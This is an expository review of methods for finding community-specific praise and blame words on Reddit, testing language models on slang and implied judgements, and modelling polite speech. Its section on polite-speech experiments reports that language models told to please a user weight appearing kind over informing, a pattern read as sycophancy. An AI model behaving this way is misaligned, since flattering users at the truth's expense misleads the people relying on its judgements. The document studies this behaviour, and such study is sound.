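The researchers chose the 250 Reddit forums with the most comments and scored the 5,000 most frequent words in each, leaving out words like "the" and comments by bots and deleted users. They then compared 1,000 random pairs of forums with enough vocabulary in common. For each pair, they took the quarter of the shared words with the strongest polarity and calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the words rank in the same order in both forums and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.41 between r/TwoX and r/sports, and 0.58 between r/TwoX and r/TheRedPill, a men's forum whose members are often in conflict with those of r/TwoX. This means r/TwoX and r/sports agree on which of two words is more positive about 70% of the time, and r/TwoX and r/TheRedPill agree about 79% of the time.

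So rivals can share more evaluative language than strangers do. A likely reason is that rivals argue about the same subjects, and an insult only works if the other side also takes it as one. For someone judging a model, hostility between two forums is a poor reason to expect different word meanings, and a difference in subject is a better one. But this is one comparison among more than 31,000 possible pairs of forums. Errors in the scores also lower the correlations, so the correlation of 0.41 probably exaggerates how much r/TwoX and r/sports differ. Scoring two random halves of one forum's comments separately would show how much of that difference is noise.

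### A simpler method for more than praise and blame

An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, use subtraction instead of a graph. They average the vectors of some positive words, subtract the average of some negative ones, and call the result an axis. A word's score is the cosine between its vector and the axis. Any pair of opposites can define an axis, and they built 732, including one from "disrespectful" to "respectful". A moderator could try one from "lazy" to "thorough" to see which words members use when they criticise effort. SentProp can also measure other qualities with different seed words. *Assessing Lexical Psychological Properties in Second Language Production* describes a study that used concrete and abstract words as seeds.

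On standard English, SemAxis ranked positive words above negative ones 92% of the time, compared with 88% for SentProp. On Twitter, the figures were 90% and 85%. These tests used vectors from very large collections, including 100 billion words of news. SentProp's strength is working with small collections, but An's group did not compare the two methods on small collections, so it is unclear which is better for a single forum.

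The result also depends heavily on the words at the ends of the axis. When the researchers tried 100 axes with a single word at each end, "good" and "bad" gave 92%, while "happy" and "evil" gave only 67%. Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each word raised the average from 78% to 81% and the worst result to 71%.

An's group handled small forums by first training vectors on 20 million comments from 200 large forums, then continuing the training on the forum of interest. They stopped before the vectors lost too much general information about English. This method can miss local senses, because the vector for a word that is rare in the forum barely moves from its starting point, so the word appears to have its general sense.

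### Finding the words that have a local sense

SentProp and SemAxis give each word a single vector per forum. If members write "sick" about both the flu and a pair of shoes, its score blends the two uses and fits neither. BERT, a language model from 2018, avoids this by producing a separate vector for every occurrence of a word, based on the sentence around it.

Lucy and Bamman used BERT on comments from May and June 2019, with 80,000 from each of their 474 forums. For each of 13,240 common words, they took 500 random comments containing it and grouped the word's vectors into clusters, which stand for its senses. They then assigned every other occurrence to the nearest cluster and calculated how specific each sense was to each forum:

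specificity = log [ P(sense | forum) / P(sense) ] / −log P(sense, forum)

A sense's specificity to a forum lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 if the sense is as common there as elsewhere. Each user counts only once per sense, so one talkative member cannot create a local sense. A word's score in a forum is the specificity of its most common sense there. Words with high scores included "nap" in r/libertarian, where it stands for the non-aggression principle, and "python" in r/elitedangerous, where it is a spaceship.

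The glossaries served as a check. Words in a forum's glossary had a median score of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for other words. About 31% of the scored glossary words were in the top 2% of all words, about fifteen times the share expected by chance. The rest fell below the top 2%, some because of errors in the clusters. In r/childfree, "spawn" is a word for children, but the method gave it the sense from gaming forums, where characters and items spawn. A high score for a word that isn't in the glossary may also be correct, as it was for "dips", so glossaries are better for checking what a method misses than for counting its false alarms.

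In *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Kruk, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small older model related to BERT, to find local senses of words. They trained it on posts from one forum at a time and compared each word's vector before and after. They treated the 10% of words whose vectors changed most as candidates for slang, names and shared stories. The forums were about gaming, technology and World of Warcraft, and each had between 13,000 and 44,000 posts.

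Fine-tuning on the World of Warcraft posts cut the model's perplexity on that forum from 1,183 to 19. However, when the researchers hid a slang word or name in a sentence and asked for the missing word, the fine-tuned model's F1 score was 0.02 out of 1, below the original model's 0.06. The measure is harsh, because it gives no credit for "kill" where the right answer was "gank" (to ambush another player). Still, the drop in perplexity didn't help the model produce the forum's own words. Some of the drop may come from learning how people write on Reddit in general. Comparing the model with a copy fine-tuned on many forums, instead of with the original, would help separate general Reddit style from local usage.

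Neither sense clusters nor shifted vectors give a word's polarity. A moderator can use them to see that people in a forum use "insane" unusually, but not whether it is praise. Someone still has to read examples or calculate a polarity score. The fine-tuned models also picked out many names that are irrelevant to a search for evaluative words, such as N'Zoth, an old god in World of Warcraft.

### How the statistics mislead

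All these methods learn from the words that appear near a word, and a word can often appear near negative words without being an insult. Among the nine gendered forums that Lucy and Mendelsohn studied, "men" was most negative in r/mensrights, because its members write about injustices to men. "Feminists" was about as negative in r/actuallesbians, where members don't generally disapprove of feminists but often complain that some feminist movements exclude LGBTQ people. "Thursdays" was one of the most positive words in r/femalefashionadvice, whose members refer to their daily outfits by the day of the week.

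An's group ran into the same problem with politics. "Immigration" looked more positive in a forum for supporters of Donald Trump than in one for supporters of Bernie Sanders. When the group read the comments, they found Trump supporters writing that they "support" or "agree" with banning immigration, so the positive words were about the ban. A quick safeguard is to read about twenty random comments for each word whose polarity seems unusual.

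Resampling the seeds doesn't catch such errors, because the topic affects all the seeds in a similar way. It may also miss a bad seed. "Nasty" is one of the ten negative seeds, but baseball fans use it to praise a pitch that is hard to hit, and a random seven of the ten will usually include it. Before running SentProp on a forum, one should check the seeds with a few members.

Whether a word is praise or blame can also depend on whom it describes. A user in r/trollxchromosomes praised a podcast by saying they were "obsessed" with it, while a user in r/mensrights criticized teachers as "feminist obsessed". Members of r/femalefashionadvice compliment someone's outfit by saying they are "jealous" of it. A difference between two forums may therefore only mean that people in one talk more about themselves. Sorting the comments by whom the word describes would show whether its meaning also differs.

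Irony is harder to detect. SentProp scored "ladies" as positive in r/mensrights, but members often used it to talk down to women. The score's large standard deviation was a hint that it might be wrong, but a consistently sarcastic forum might produce a stable score with the wrong sign. Even BERT's separate vectors for each use of a word may not help if a sarcastic sentence looks just like a sincere one.

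Rare words drop out of the data or get unreliable scores. Lucy and Bamman clustered only words that occurred in at least 350 of their forums, which excludes any evaluative word that just a few communities use. They also left out the 1,044 multi-word glossary entries. A program that splits text at hyphens would also miss "low-effort" and score "low" and "effort" separately. When Lucy and Mendelsohn compared forums, they gave a word a zero in any forum where they had no score for it. This is reasonable for comparing whole vocabularies, but in a dictionary for moderators it would make words look neutral when there was no evidence about them.

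A forum's comments also include some by visitors, who may be hostile. Hamilton's group removed bots but could not remove people who came to r/TwoX to argue. One remedy is to keep only comments by loyal users, whom Lucy and Bamman defined as people who post at least half of their comments in one forum. Both political forums in the SemAxis study banned critics, which also removes outsiders, but the remaining text then reflects only the usage of the members who were allowed to stay.

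Scores can also become outdated as words change. The Reddit scores describe 2014, and some words may have shifted between praise and blame in the comments a model reads today. Hamilton's historical study, which compared 1850 to 1880 with 1970 to 2000, found that more than a quarter of all words moved between positive, neutral and negative. "Pathetic", for example, was once closer in meaning to "passionate". Slang can presumably change much faster. If a forum is large enough, one can score each year separately, but in a small forum a difference between two years may be due to chance. Kruk's group cites work by Liu, Medlar and Glowacka (2021) that tests for this in the forum of Liverpool football supporters. A test of this kind shuffles comments between the two periods many times and checks whether the real change is larger than the changes that shuffling produces.

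### Asking members

The most direct evidence comes from showing members real comments and asking how the word is used in each. Ordinary paid annotators are a poor substitute because, as Hamilton and colleagues point out, outsiders may not understand the social setting of an obscure forum. Lucy and Bamman cite earlier research in which newcomers took eight or nine months to pick up a community's norms, so giving annotators a short briefing is unlikely to be enough.

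Members should see the comment with the one it replies to, because irony and the target of a remark are often clear only from the exchange. The question should be whether the writer meant praise, criticism or neither. Asking whether the comment is positive may lead people to judge its topic instead, which is the same error that the statistics produce. Each member should answer alone before any discussion, because otherwise one confident person can decide the answer for everyone.

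Members can't judge a whole vocabulary. For example, judging 5,000 words, with 20 comments per word and three members per comment, would take 300,000 judgements, or more than 800 hours at ten seconds each. Judging 60 words the same way would take 3,600 judgements and 10 hours. The glossary and the statistics should therefore guide the choice of those 60 words. The list should also include some words that looked ordinary, to find out what the statistics missed.

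Twenty comments are enough to show that a community has clearly reversed a word's usual meaning, but too few to measure how often it uses a word as praise when the usage is mixed. If 16 of 20 random comments use "insane" as praise, the true share in the forum could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 70% to 87%. A model that always reads "insane" as praise would be wrong about one time in five, so a test should keep the individual comments and their labels rather than record only that the word is positive.

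It isn't obvious who counts as a member. Recruiting only loyal users would hide any difference between them and people who visit once a week. The number of comments someone posts isn't a good measure of competence either. Lucy and Bamman found no meaningful link between how much people posted in a forum and how likely they were to use its local words.

Members will sometimes disagree, as researchers have found among people whom a slur targets and among moderators applying the same rule. An agreement statistic can show that they disagree but not why. Suppose ten members each label the same 50 comments, and every comment gets six votes for praise and four for criticism. If the same four people vote for criticism every time, the community probably contains two groups with different senses of the word. If a different four do so each time, the comments are probably ambiguous. Krippendorff's alpha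 does not depend on who cast each vote, so it is −0.11 in both cases, slightly worse than chance.

The two cases call for different tests of a model. When there are two groups, the test can keep both senses and check whether the model can identify from context which group is speaking. When the comments are ambiguous, a confident answer is a mistake even if it matches the majority. In either case, taking the majority vote would treat one side of a real disagreement as the only correct answer, and the model would lose marks for agreeing with four members out of ten.

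Having a language model label the comments saves the members' time and helps find candidates, but the labels can't then serve as the standard for testing the same model, or a closely related one that is likely to make the same mistakes. If a model reads every "soft" in r/sports as gentle, the same error will appear in both the labels and its test answers, so its wrong answers will be marked correct.

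## Testing whether a model knows the local sense

Suppose the members of r/sports have judged a set of comments and agree that "soft" is an insult there. The quickest way to test a model on this is to ask it what "soft" means on a sports forum. A tester can also remove the word from a comment and ask the model to fill the gap, or leave the word in and ask whether the writer means praise or criticism. A model can do well on one test and badly on another because some prompts reveal much more of the answer.

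### Asking for a definition

Denitto and Savoldi asked models for definitions in their 2026 experiment on queer slang. To build their test set, SLANG-Q, they searched 185,795 entries in Urban Dictionary, a slang dictionary, for 118 queer slang terms and found 3,184 sentences. They discarded 1,833 of these, more than half, because the term had an unrelated meaning, and another 327 because they were harmful or vulgar. The remaining 1,024 sentences cover 77 of the terms.

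Each prompt gave the term either alone or with its sentence, and addressed the model as either "a language expert" or "a queer internet slang expert", which makes four conditions. Denitto and Savoldi scored all the answers from four models automatically, but marked answers by hand only for two models in the two most different conditions.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
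|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, term, neutral | 70% | 4% | 26% | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sentence, community named | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout, term, neutral | 64% | 8% | 28% | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout, sentence, community named | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.86 |

Given only the word "ace", Claude defined it as great skill or success and missed its use in queer slang as short for "asexual". Claude made no mistakes in the sample with both cues, so it had probably learned the slang sense of common terms like this one but gave the general sense by default.

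The hand-marked answers can't show which cue helped, because each prompt contained either both cues or neither. The wording of the prompts also exaggerates the contrast. The neutral prompt asked the model to list several meanings only if people often use them in similar contexts, which discourages a model that knows both senses of "bear" from mentioning the second. The other prompt stated that the term was queer slang, but comments on a real forum aren't labelled that way. The 70% therefore probably understates what Claude knows, and the 100% overstates how often it would recognise the slang sense unaided.

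Some mistakes persisted despite both cues. Llama 4 Scout explained "bi panic" as alarm at a threat to one's bisexuality, but people usually use it light-heartedly to mean being flustered by attraction. Denitto and Savoldi counted this answer as partly correct, but in a test of evaluative words it should count as wrong, because the model identified the right community but got the evaluation wrong. Other definitions gave the core meaning but left out that a term belongs to African-American or Latinx queer communities, that members have reclaimed it, or that it can be harmful when outsiders use it. A model could therefore define such a word correctly and still use it offensively.

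### Checking the scores and the test sentences

Both automatic scores in the table barely changed, although the definitions improved a lot. ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference definition. BERTScore compares the two texts using vectors that represent each word in context, so it also gives credit for synonyms. The scores probably changed little because a wrong definition of "ace" may still share a good deal of wording with the right one, such as "a term for a person who".

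Before the experiment, Denitto and Savoldi used BERTScore to compare correct definitions worded in different ways, which scored between 0.90 and 0.92. They did not report the same check for wrong definitions, which would take only a few minutes. One could score a definition of the animal against the slang definition of "bear". If the result is close to the model's usual score, the measure doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Automatic scoring can also penalise a correct answer for including the everyday meaning.

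The models may have seen the test sentences in training, since the sentences came from a public website. To check, Denitto and Savoldi gave each model a quiz that asked it to pick the original sentence from among slightly reworded copies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised an estimated 57% to 62% of the sentences, Llama 4 Scout 11% to 17%, and Qwen3 32B none. But GPT-5.5 wrote the copies, so a strong model might sometimes have picked the original just because it sounded more human.

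A test of definitions is still valid if the model saw the test sentences in training, because reading Urban Dictionary is a good way to learn slang. Prior exposure matters more when the test asks about a particular sentence. The model may remember the explanation that came with that sentence and do worse on new comments, which are the ones a moderator needs help with. The safest test sentences are ones that community members wrote for the test or posted after the model's training ended. Sentences written by another model are riskier. When researchers at the University of Manchester had people rate slang sentences by GPT-3.5, the sentences averaged 4.6 out of 5 for using the right sense but only 3.6 for matching the register.

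### Filling a gap

One can also test a model without asking it anything, by looking at the probabilities it gives to words. In *Toward Informal Language Processing*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) paired slang from the subtitles of 100 American and British films with plain words, as in "that jacket is blazing" and "that jacket is excellent", and compared the probabilities of the two words in the same position in the sentence. In a line where "pissed" meant "angry", BERT gave "pissed" about one thirtieth of the probability of "angry", while GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, gave "pissed" one and a half times the probability of "angry".

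A high probability shows that the model predicts the word, but not in which sense. "Blazing" means excellent in American slang and angry in British slang. The test works in a sentence about a jacket because a jacket can't be angry. When a word has both a positive and a negative sense, the test sentence has to rule out one of them.

Sun and colleagues also asked models whether a sentence contained slang. Most models detected British slang more often than American slang, although they gave the American words higher probabilities. They seem to have labeled a word as slang when its use was rare in their training text. Asking a model whether "insane" is slang is therefore a poor test of whether it has learned the local sense, because a model trained on many examples of that sense may label it ordinary English.

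In a further test, the models had to guess which country a sentence came from. Hiding the slang word made GPT-3 do much worse, while hiding another word often had a smaller effect. GPT-3 had evidently learned to connect slang with the people who use it, but BERT and similar models showed no clear sign of this. The researchers concluded that GPT models probably learn slang senses as rare additional meanings. All these models are now very old. The method also needs probabilities that OpenAI no longer provides, so it is mainly useful for open models.

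In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) asked seven small language models to fill in missing slang expressions. The 377 expressions were Australian and Indian, and included "far out", which Australians use to express surprise or to call something excellent. The models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, produced the missing expression 2% of the time on average. When the prompt added that the answer was Australian or Indian slang, the four models that could follow such an instruction were right 4% of the time. When the models chose from four options, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

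The first two scores are low partly because only the exact expression counted as correct. Native speakers looked at 120 of the worst answers from one model, OLMo 2. In 35, the model used a literal or more general word, such as "pie" for "maggot bag" (a meat pie) or "behemoth" for "absolute unit". Such answers show that the model understood the sentence, but not whether it knows the slang. Another 38 were nonsense, such as "34" for "amber fluid" (beer).

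The multiple-choice score has the opposite problem, because some of the wrong options were too easy to rule out. In one example, someone has been bitten by a "mossie", and the wrong options are "gonski", "ripping" and "munted". A reader who knows no Australian slang can see that the last two don't fit after "a". Results varied a lot between models. The best, Qwen3 4B, chose correctly about 80% of the time for Indian slang and 60% for Australian.

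To vary the test, Dilsiz and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,492 new scenes with the same expressions. With the hint about slang, the models found 7% of the missing expressions in the Urban Dictionary sentences but only 2% in the new scenes. The researchers suspect that the models had seen some of the Urban Dictionary sentences in training, but the new scenes were also much longer and more polished. The multiple-choice score hardly changed (50% and 49%), so memorisation probably contributed little to it.

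Gap tests work better for nouns than for words of praise and blame. In "that goal was ___", for example, both "insane" and "brilliant" fit. A model that answers "brilliant" has interpreted the comment correctly but may still treat "insane" as an insult.

### Deciding which sense a writer means

A more direct test is to leave the word in its sentence and ask the model what it means there. Models are now very good at this with ordinary words. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence and a list of dictionary senses for one of its words. GPT-5.5 chose the right sense 95.6% of the time, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%. Always choosing the most common sense gives 61.6%. If one of these models misreads "soft" in a hockey comment, the reason is unlikely to be a general inability to use context. But choosing from a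 list is easier than writing a definition, because the model doesn't have to know which senses exist. And if the dictionary lacks the local sense, the model can't choose it.

Errors in the answer key can also make a model look worse than it is. Against the original key for these sentences, the same answers from GPT-5.5 scored 85.4%. Two rounds of corrections to the key raised that score by ten points. In the second round, three lexicographers reviewed 363 disputed items, changed 211 answers and dropped 56 items they couldn't settle. GPT-5.5 had helped to select the disputed items, but Claude Fable 5, which came out later, gained almost as much from the corrections. So when a strong model disagrees with the members' label for a comment, it's worth showing the comment to several members again before counting the model as wrong.

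A model can score well overall and still fail on slang. For *The BD-LSC Dataset*, Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026) had people label more than 12,000 uses of ten words with both slang and standard senses. One was "chronic", which describes long-lasting illnesses but can also mean "excellent" or refer to someone with a particularly bad habit. With some examples in the prompt, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the right sense 77% to 83% of the time, depending on the period of the texts. But its macro-F1, which gives rare senses as much weight as common ones, was only 0.49 to 0.54 out of 1.

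Suppose a word has its general sense in 90 of 100 test sentences and its local sense in the other 10. A model that has never learned the local sense, and so always chooses the general one, is right 90% of the time but gets every local use wrong. Its macro-F1 is 0.47. A test should therefore report the score for local uses separately.

A moderator may care more about whether a model can apply a definition than about what it already knows. Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026), in *From Utterances to Networks*, tested this with 1,333 comments and the glossaries of 23 subreddits. On r/asoiaf, a forum about the novels behind *Game of Thrones*, "book!" marks a character as the novels portray them, as in "book!Sansa". But someone excited for "this book!" just means the book. The model received one word's definition, the comment and up to two earlier comments in the thread, and had to decide whether the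 word had its glossary meaning. The best of four small open models, Gemma 4 E4B, reached an F1 score of 93.4 out of 100.

When the prompt contained the whole glossary and the model had to find all the local uses itself, Gemma's score fell to 84.0 and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 86.6 to 63.2. The researchers blame the longer prompts, which often led models to add remarks of their own instead of just listing the words. It is better to include only the entries for words that occur in the comment, as Wang and colleagues did when they went on to analyse many more comments.

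A score like 93.4 should be compared with what a program would get by always giving the same answer. The researchers marked 1,133 uses of glossary words, and 961 of these had the local meaning, so a program that always answered "local" would get an F1 of about 92 on them. The full test had 1,853 questions, though. If the answer to the other 720 is "not local", as the totals suggest, the same program would get only about 68 overall, and Gemma did far better than that. The researchers report no separate score for the 172 cases where a glossary word had another meaning, which are the ones where a model that relies too much on the glossary would go wrong.

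The researchers labelled the comments themselves, using the glossary and the internet. On 50 comments that all three labelled, their Fleiss' kappa (an agreement statistic for more than two raters) was 0.78. That is good agreement, but matching a comment to a written definition is easier than judging an insult. Many glossary entries are names and abbreviations, and a model that recognises those may still misread "soft". A definition is not enough to interpret a reclaimed slur, because the meaning also depends on who is speaking.

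### A small test for one word

A moderator can build a test for one evaluative word with the help of a few members. For "soft" on a hockey forum, they could pick 40 recent comments that use the word as criticism and 20 that don't. The 20 should include some with "soft hands", which is a compliment in hockey. Some of the comments should be short and free of hockey terms, such as "He's gone soft this year", because a comment about pucks and penalties is enough to show that it came from a hockey forum.

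Each of the 40 critical comments then needs a second version that replaces "soft" with a plain word such as "weak". The model receives every comment and every reworded version twice, once with a note that it comes from a hockey forum and once without. Each time, the model classifies the writer's meaning as praise, criticism or neither. The prompt should not mention slang or special meanings. Each question needs a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The order of the three options should vary because models can favour an option for its position.

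The table shows how to read the results for the 40 comments in which "soft" is criticism.

| Forum not named | Forum named | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly right | The model knows the local sense, and the comments are enough to bring it out. |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly right | The model knows the sense but doesn't use it by default. Prompts should name the forum. |
| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | The model hasn't learned the sense, or the forum's name doesn't bring it out. |
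| Mostly right | Mostly wrong | The name misleads the model, perhaps because it has learned something false about the forum. |

If the model is wrong in both conditions, the next step is to add the members' definition of "soft" to the prompt and run the test again. If the answers improve, the model can use the sense once it has the definition. If they don't, it may need examples of comments that members have already judged.

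The twins show whether the word "soft" is the problem. If the model also misreads "He's gone weak this year", its trouble is with the rest of the comment. The 20 other comments show whether the model applies the local sense too broadly. If naming the forum makes it treat "soft hands" as an insult, it may be following a crude rule that "soft" is always bad in hockey. If naming a parenting forum instead improves the answers just as much as naming the hockey forum, the model is probably reacting to the mention of any forum.

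With only 40 comments, a small difference could easily be due to chance. Suppose the model gets 22 right without the forum's name and 34 with it, because 13 answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. If the name made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would happen about once in 500 tests. A split at least as uneven as 3 to 1, with only four changed answers, would happen more than half the time.

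The model should also explain each answer in a sentence, and members should grade the explanations without knowing which prompt produced them. A model might label "He's gone soft this year" as criticism but explain that the player has put on weight. The label would match the members' label even though the model had misinterpreted "soft".

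## Testing whether a model hears the judgement a speaker implies

Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poetry, how it was. "It wasn't terrible," Ann says. Most people would take this as a poor verdict, although her words rule out only the worst verdict. A model that has learned exactly what "terrible" means to Ann and Bob can still report that Ann was satisfied. Criticism is even harder to detect in "It was interesting," because that sentence contains no negative word.

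To work out Ann's verdict, Bob has to know what she could have said instead. "It was good" is shorter and would have pleased him, so she probably avoided it because she didn't think the poem was good. He also needs some idea of her aims. A friend who wants to spare his feelings will avoid "terrible" whatever she thinks of the poem, but an examiner may not. In a group where people tell poets to their faces that a poem is terrible, "it wasn't terrible" may mean only that the poem wasn't terrible. Grice's account of implicature explains why Bob's inference is reasonable, but not how confident he should be in it.

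### The Rational Speech Act model of polite speech

Rational Speech Act (RSA) models express this reasoning mathematically. In them, a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and the listener infers the speaker's opinion and aims from those words. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) presents such a model for feedback like Ann's. The model represents her opinion as a state s, from zero to three hearts, and her remark as w.

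The model starts with a literal listener, L0, who takes words at face value:

P_L0(s | w) ∝ (how well w fits s) × P(s)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(s) is what the listener believed about the poem beforehand. A speaker, S1, who has this listener in mind gives each possible remark a utility:

U(w; s, φ) = φ × ln P_L0(s | w) + (1 − φ) × E[V(s)] − C(w)

The first term measures how informative the remark is, and is highest when the listener would guess the speaker's real opinion. The second measures kindness. It is the average value, in hearts, of the rating the listener would think he had earned, whether or not he had. The weight φ is 1 for a speaker who only wants to inform and 0 for one who only wants to please. C(w) is a small cost for longer remarks. The speaker then chooses a remark with probability

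P_S1(w | s, φ) ∝ exp(α × U(w; s, φ))

where a higher α means that the speaker picks the best remark more consistently. The pragmatic listener, L1, reasons backwards from the remark to the opinion and the aim together:

P_L1(s, φ | w) ∝ P_S1(w | s, φ) × P(s) × P(φ)

P(φ) is what the listener expects of speakers before they speak, and it is the part of the model that can reflect the community. Yoon and colleagues treated all values of φ as equally likely but note that these expectations plausibly vary by culture and context.

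### One phrase in a blunt and a polite community

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A poem is either weak (zero hearts) or good (three hearts), and both are equally likely. Ann can say "It was terrible", "It wasn't terrible" or "It was good". Taken literally, these remarks imply a 5%, 60% and 95% chance, respectively, that the poem is good. The cost term is zero and α is 3. Plain speakers have a φ of 1 and tactful ones a φ of 0.5.

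For a tactful speaker who has heard a weak poem, the utility of "It wasn't terrible" is

0.5 × ln 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 3) = 0.44

The same formula gives 0.05 for "It was terrible", which is accurate but unkind, and −0.07 for "It was good", which is kind but misleading. The table shows how often each speaker would choose each remark.

| Speaker and poem | "It was terrible" | "It wasn't terrible" | "It was good" |
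|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, weak poem | 93.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain, good poem | 0.0% | 20.1% | 79.9% |
| Tactful, weak poem | 20.2% | 65.7% | 14.0% |
| Tactful, good poem | 0.0% | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Suppose that nine in ten speakers in the blunt community are plain, and nine in ten in the polite community are tactful. In the blunt community, the phrase follows a weak poem with probability 0.9 × 0.069 + 0.1 × 0.657 = 0.128, and a good one with probability 0.9 × 0.201 + 0.1 × 0.094 = 0.190. The probability that the poem is weak is therefore

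0.128 / (0.128 + 0.190) = 0.40

In the polite community, the same calculation gives 0.598 / (0.598 + 0.105) = 0.85. The probability was 0.5 before Ann spoke, so "It wasn't terrible" is mildly good news in the blunt community and bad news in the polite one, although its literal meaning is the same in both. In the blunt community, her remark also raises the listener's probability that she is one of the tactful few from 10% to 24%.

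The inference in this example also depends on what else the speaker could have said. If nobody in the polite community ever said "It was good", a tactful speaker would have to describe good poems as "not terrible" too, and the probability that a poem described this way is weak would fall from 85% to 41%. A model can't interpret a speaker's restraint correctly unless it has learned how the speaker's group normally praises things.

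### What people do

The full model adds a more sophisticated speaker, who thinks about the pragmatic listener and cares what he will conclude about her:

U_total = ω_inf × ln P_L1(s | w) + ω_soc × E[V(s)] + ω_pres × ln P_L1(φ | w) − C(w)

The three weights ω measure how much the speaker cares about informing the listener, being kind to him, and appearing to have a particular mix φ of honesty and kindness.

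To test the model, Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenarios, which combined four ratings with three aims (to inform, to be kind, or both). For each scenario, they chose "It was" or "It wasn't" and then "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad, they chose "wasn't" more often if they had to be both informative and kind than if they had only one aim.

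The full model explained 97% of the variation in the replies, but a version without the kindness term explained 96%, so fit alone barely distinguishes them. A comparison that penalises flexible models favoured the full model by at least 50,000 to 1. The full model was also the only version that reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work was truly bad. For people who aimed to be both informative and kind, the fitted weights were 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for appearance. If the model is right, people soften bad news more to look honest and kind than to make the listener feel good.

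The model also predicts that someone who wants to look honest will be harsher than someone who is just being honest, because harsh words can't be mistaken for kindness. Yoon and colleagues suggest that this could make a group overly critical.

### Polite-speech experiments on language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave these scenarios to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o4-mini, and calculated which weights best explained the replies. They used a scale of one to five stars, and compared models that answered at once with models that reasoned first. Without any instruction about aims, the models that reasoned gave more weight to appearing informative. A low reasoning budget raised φ, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.23, and a medium one raised it by 0.21.

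The researchers also told the models to be informative, to make someone feel good, or to balance the two. These instructions changed the models' behaviour much more than they change people's. The weight on informing followed the human pattern across the three aims, but the weights on being kind and on appearing kind did not. When told to make someone feel good, the models put a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on informing or being kind. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, or pleasing the user at the expense of the truth. They have not checked whether models trained to be sycophantic also show it.

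A second experiment tracked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through further training on examples of preferred answers. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the examples or the training method, so a developer who wants a franker model may do better to start from a different one.

These weights are only a rough summary of what the models did. On replies held back from the fitting, their average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. The weights also describe how a model chooses among eight fixed replies, while people giving feedback have far more to choose from.

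Zhao and Hawkins (2025) tested both situations in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*. With the eight replies, the rank correlation between a model's choices and people's was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models usually gave the same reply every time, whereas people's choices varied. Zhao and Hawkins conclude that models are worse at pure honesty than at pure kindness, because they sometimes soften criticism even when told only to inform, but this depends on the measure. By ordinary correlation, most of the 11 models were closer to people when the aim was kindness, but by rank correlation most were closer when the aim was to inform.

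In the free-writing test, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own replies to the scenarios. Only 527 of the 1,248 replies contained a simple verdict like "It was good", and only 35 of those used negation. Phrases like "It wasn't terrible", though convenient for experiments, are therefore rare in practice. For a poem that deserved no hearts, one person wrote, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." One model's reply began with praise for the effort and the potential, followed by a comment that the rhythm needed work.

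Another 156 people compared the replies and preferred the model's to the human's 66% of the time. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that these evaluators paid little attention to the rating and chose whatever sounded nicer, so the result doesn't show that the models conveyed the verdict better. They also found that the models hedged more than people did when praising good work. A reader who expects hedges only around criticism could take such praise for a polite rejection, as in the worked example. This risk is plausible but untested, because nobody in the study had to guess the rating from the reply.

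### A model as a judge of hints

Zhao and Hawkins sorted the polite phrases in their replies into four kinds, based on Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness: blunt statements, friendly ones that build rapport, hedged ones, and hints that leave the listener to work out the point. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether a model could recognise these kinds, using GPT Luna 5.6 to label 135 items from the collection. The model agreed with the human labels on 70% of the items. It recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 hints.

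Li and colleagues attribute the failure to how the remarks were labelled. The human labellers knew the speaker's private rating, so they could call "It was interesting" a hint if the rating was zero hearts, but the model saw only the remark. Most of the 14 hints were plain evaluations such as "It was not good", which count as indirect only if the reader knows that the speaker thought even worse of the work. A person without the rating would probably have missed many of them too. The prompt also included a warning not to treat an opening like "Interesting that ..." as a sign of a hint.

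The perfect score on blunt remarks means less because the model overused that label. It called 63 of the 135 items blunt, including 11 hints, 11 friendly remarks and 10 hedged ones. It did better on rewritten remarks from Werewolf, a game in which players try to find the liars among them. There the indirectness was in the words themselves, and the model recognised six of nine hints.

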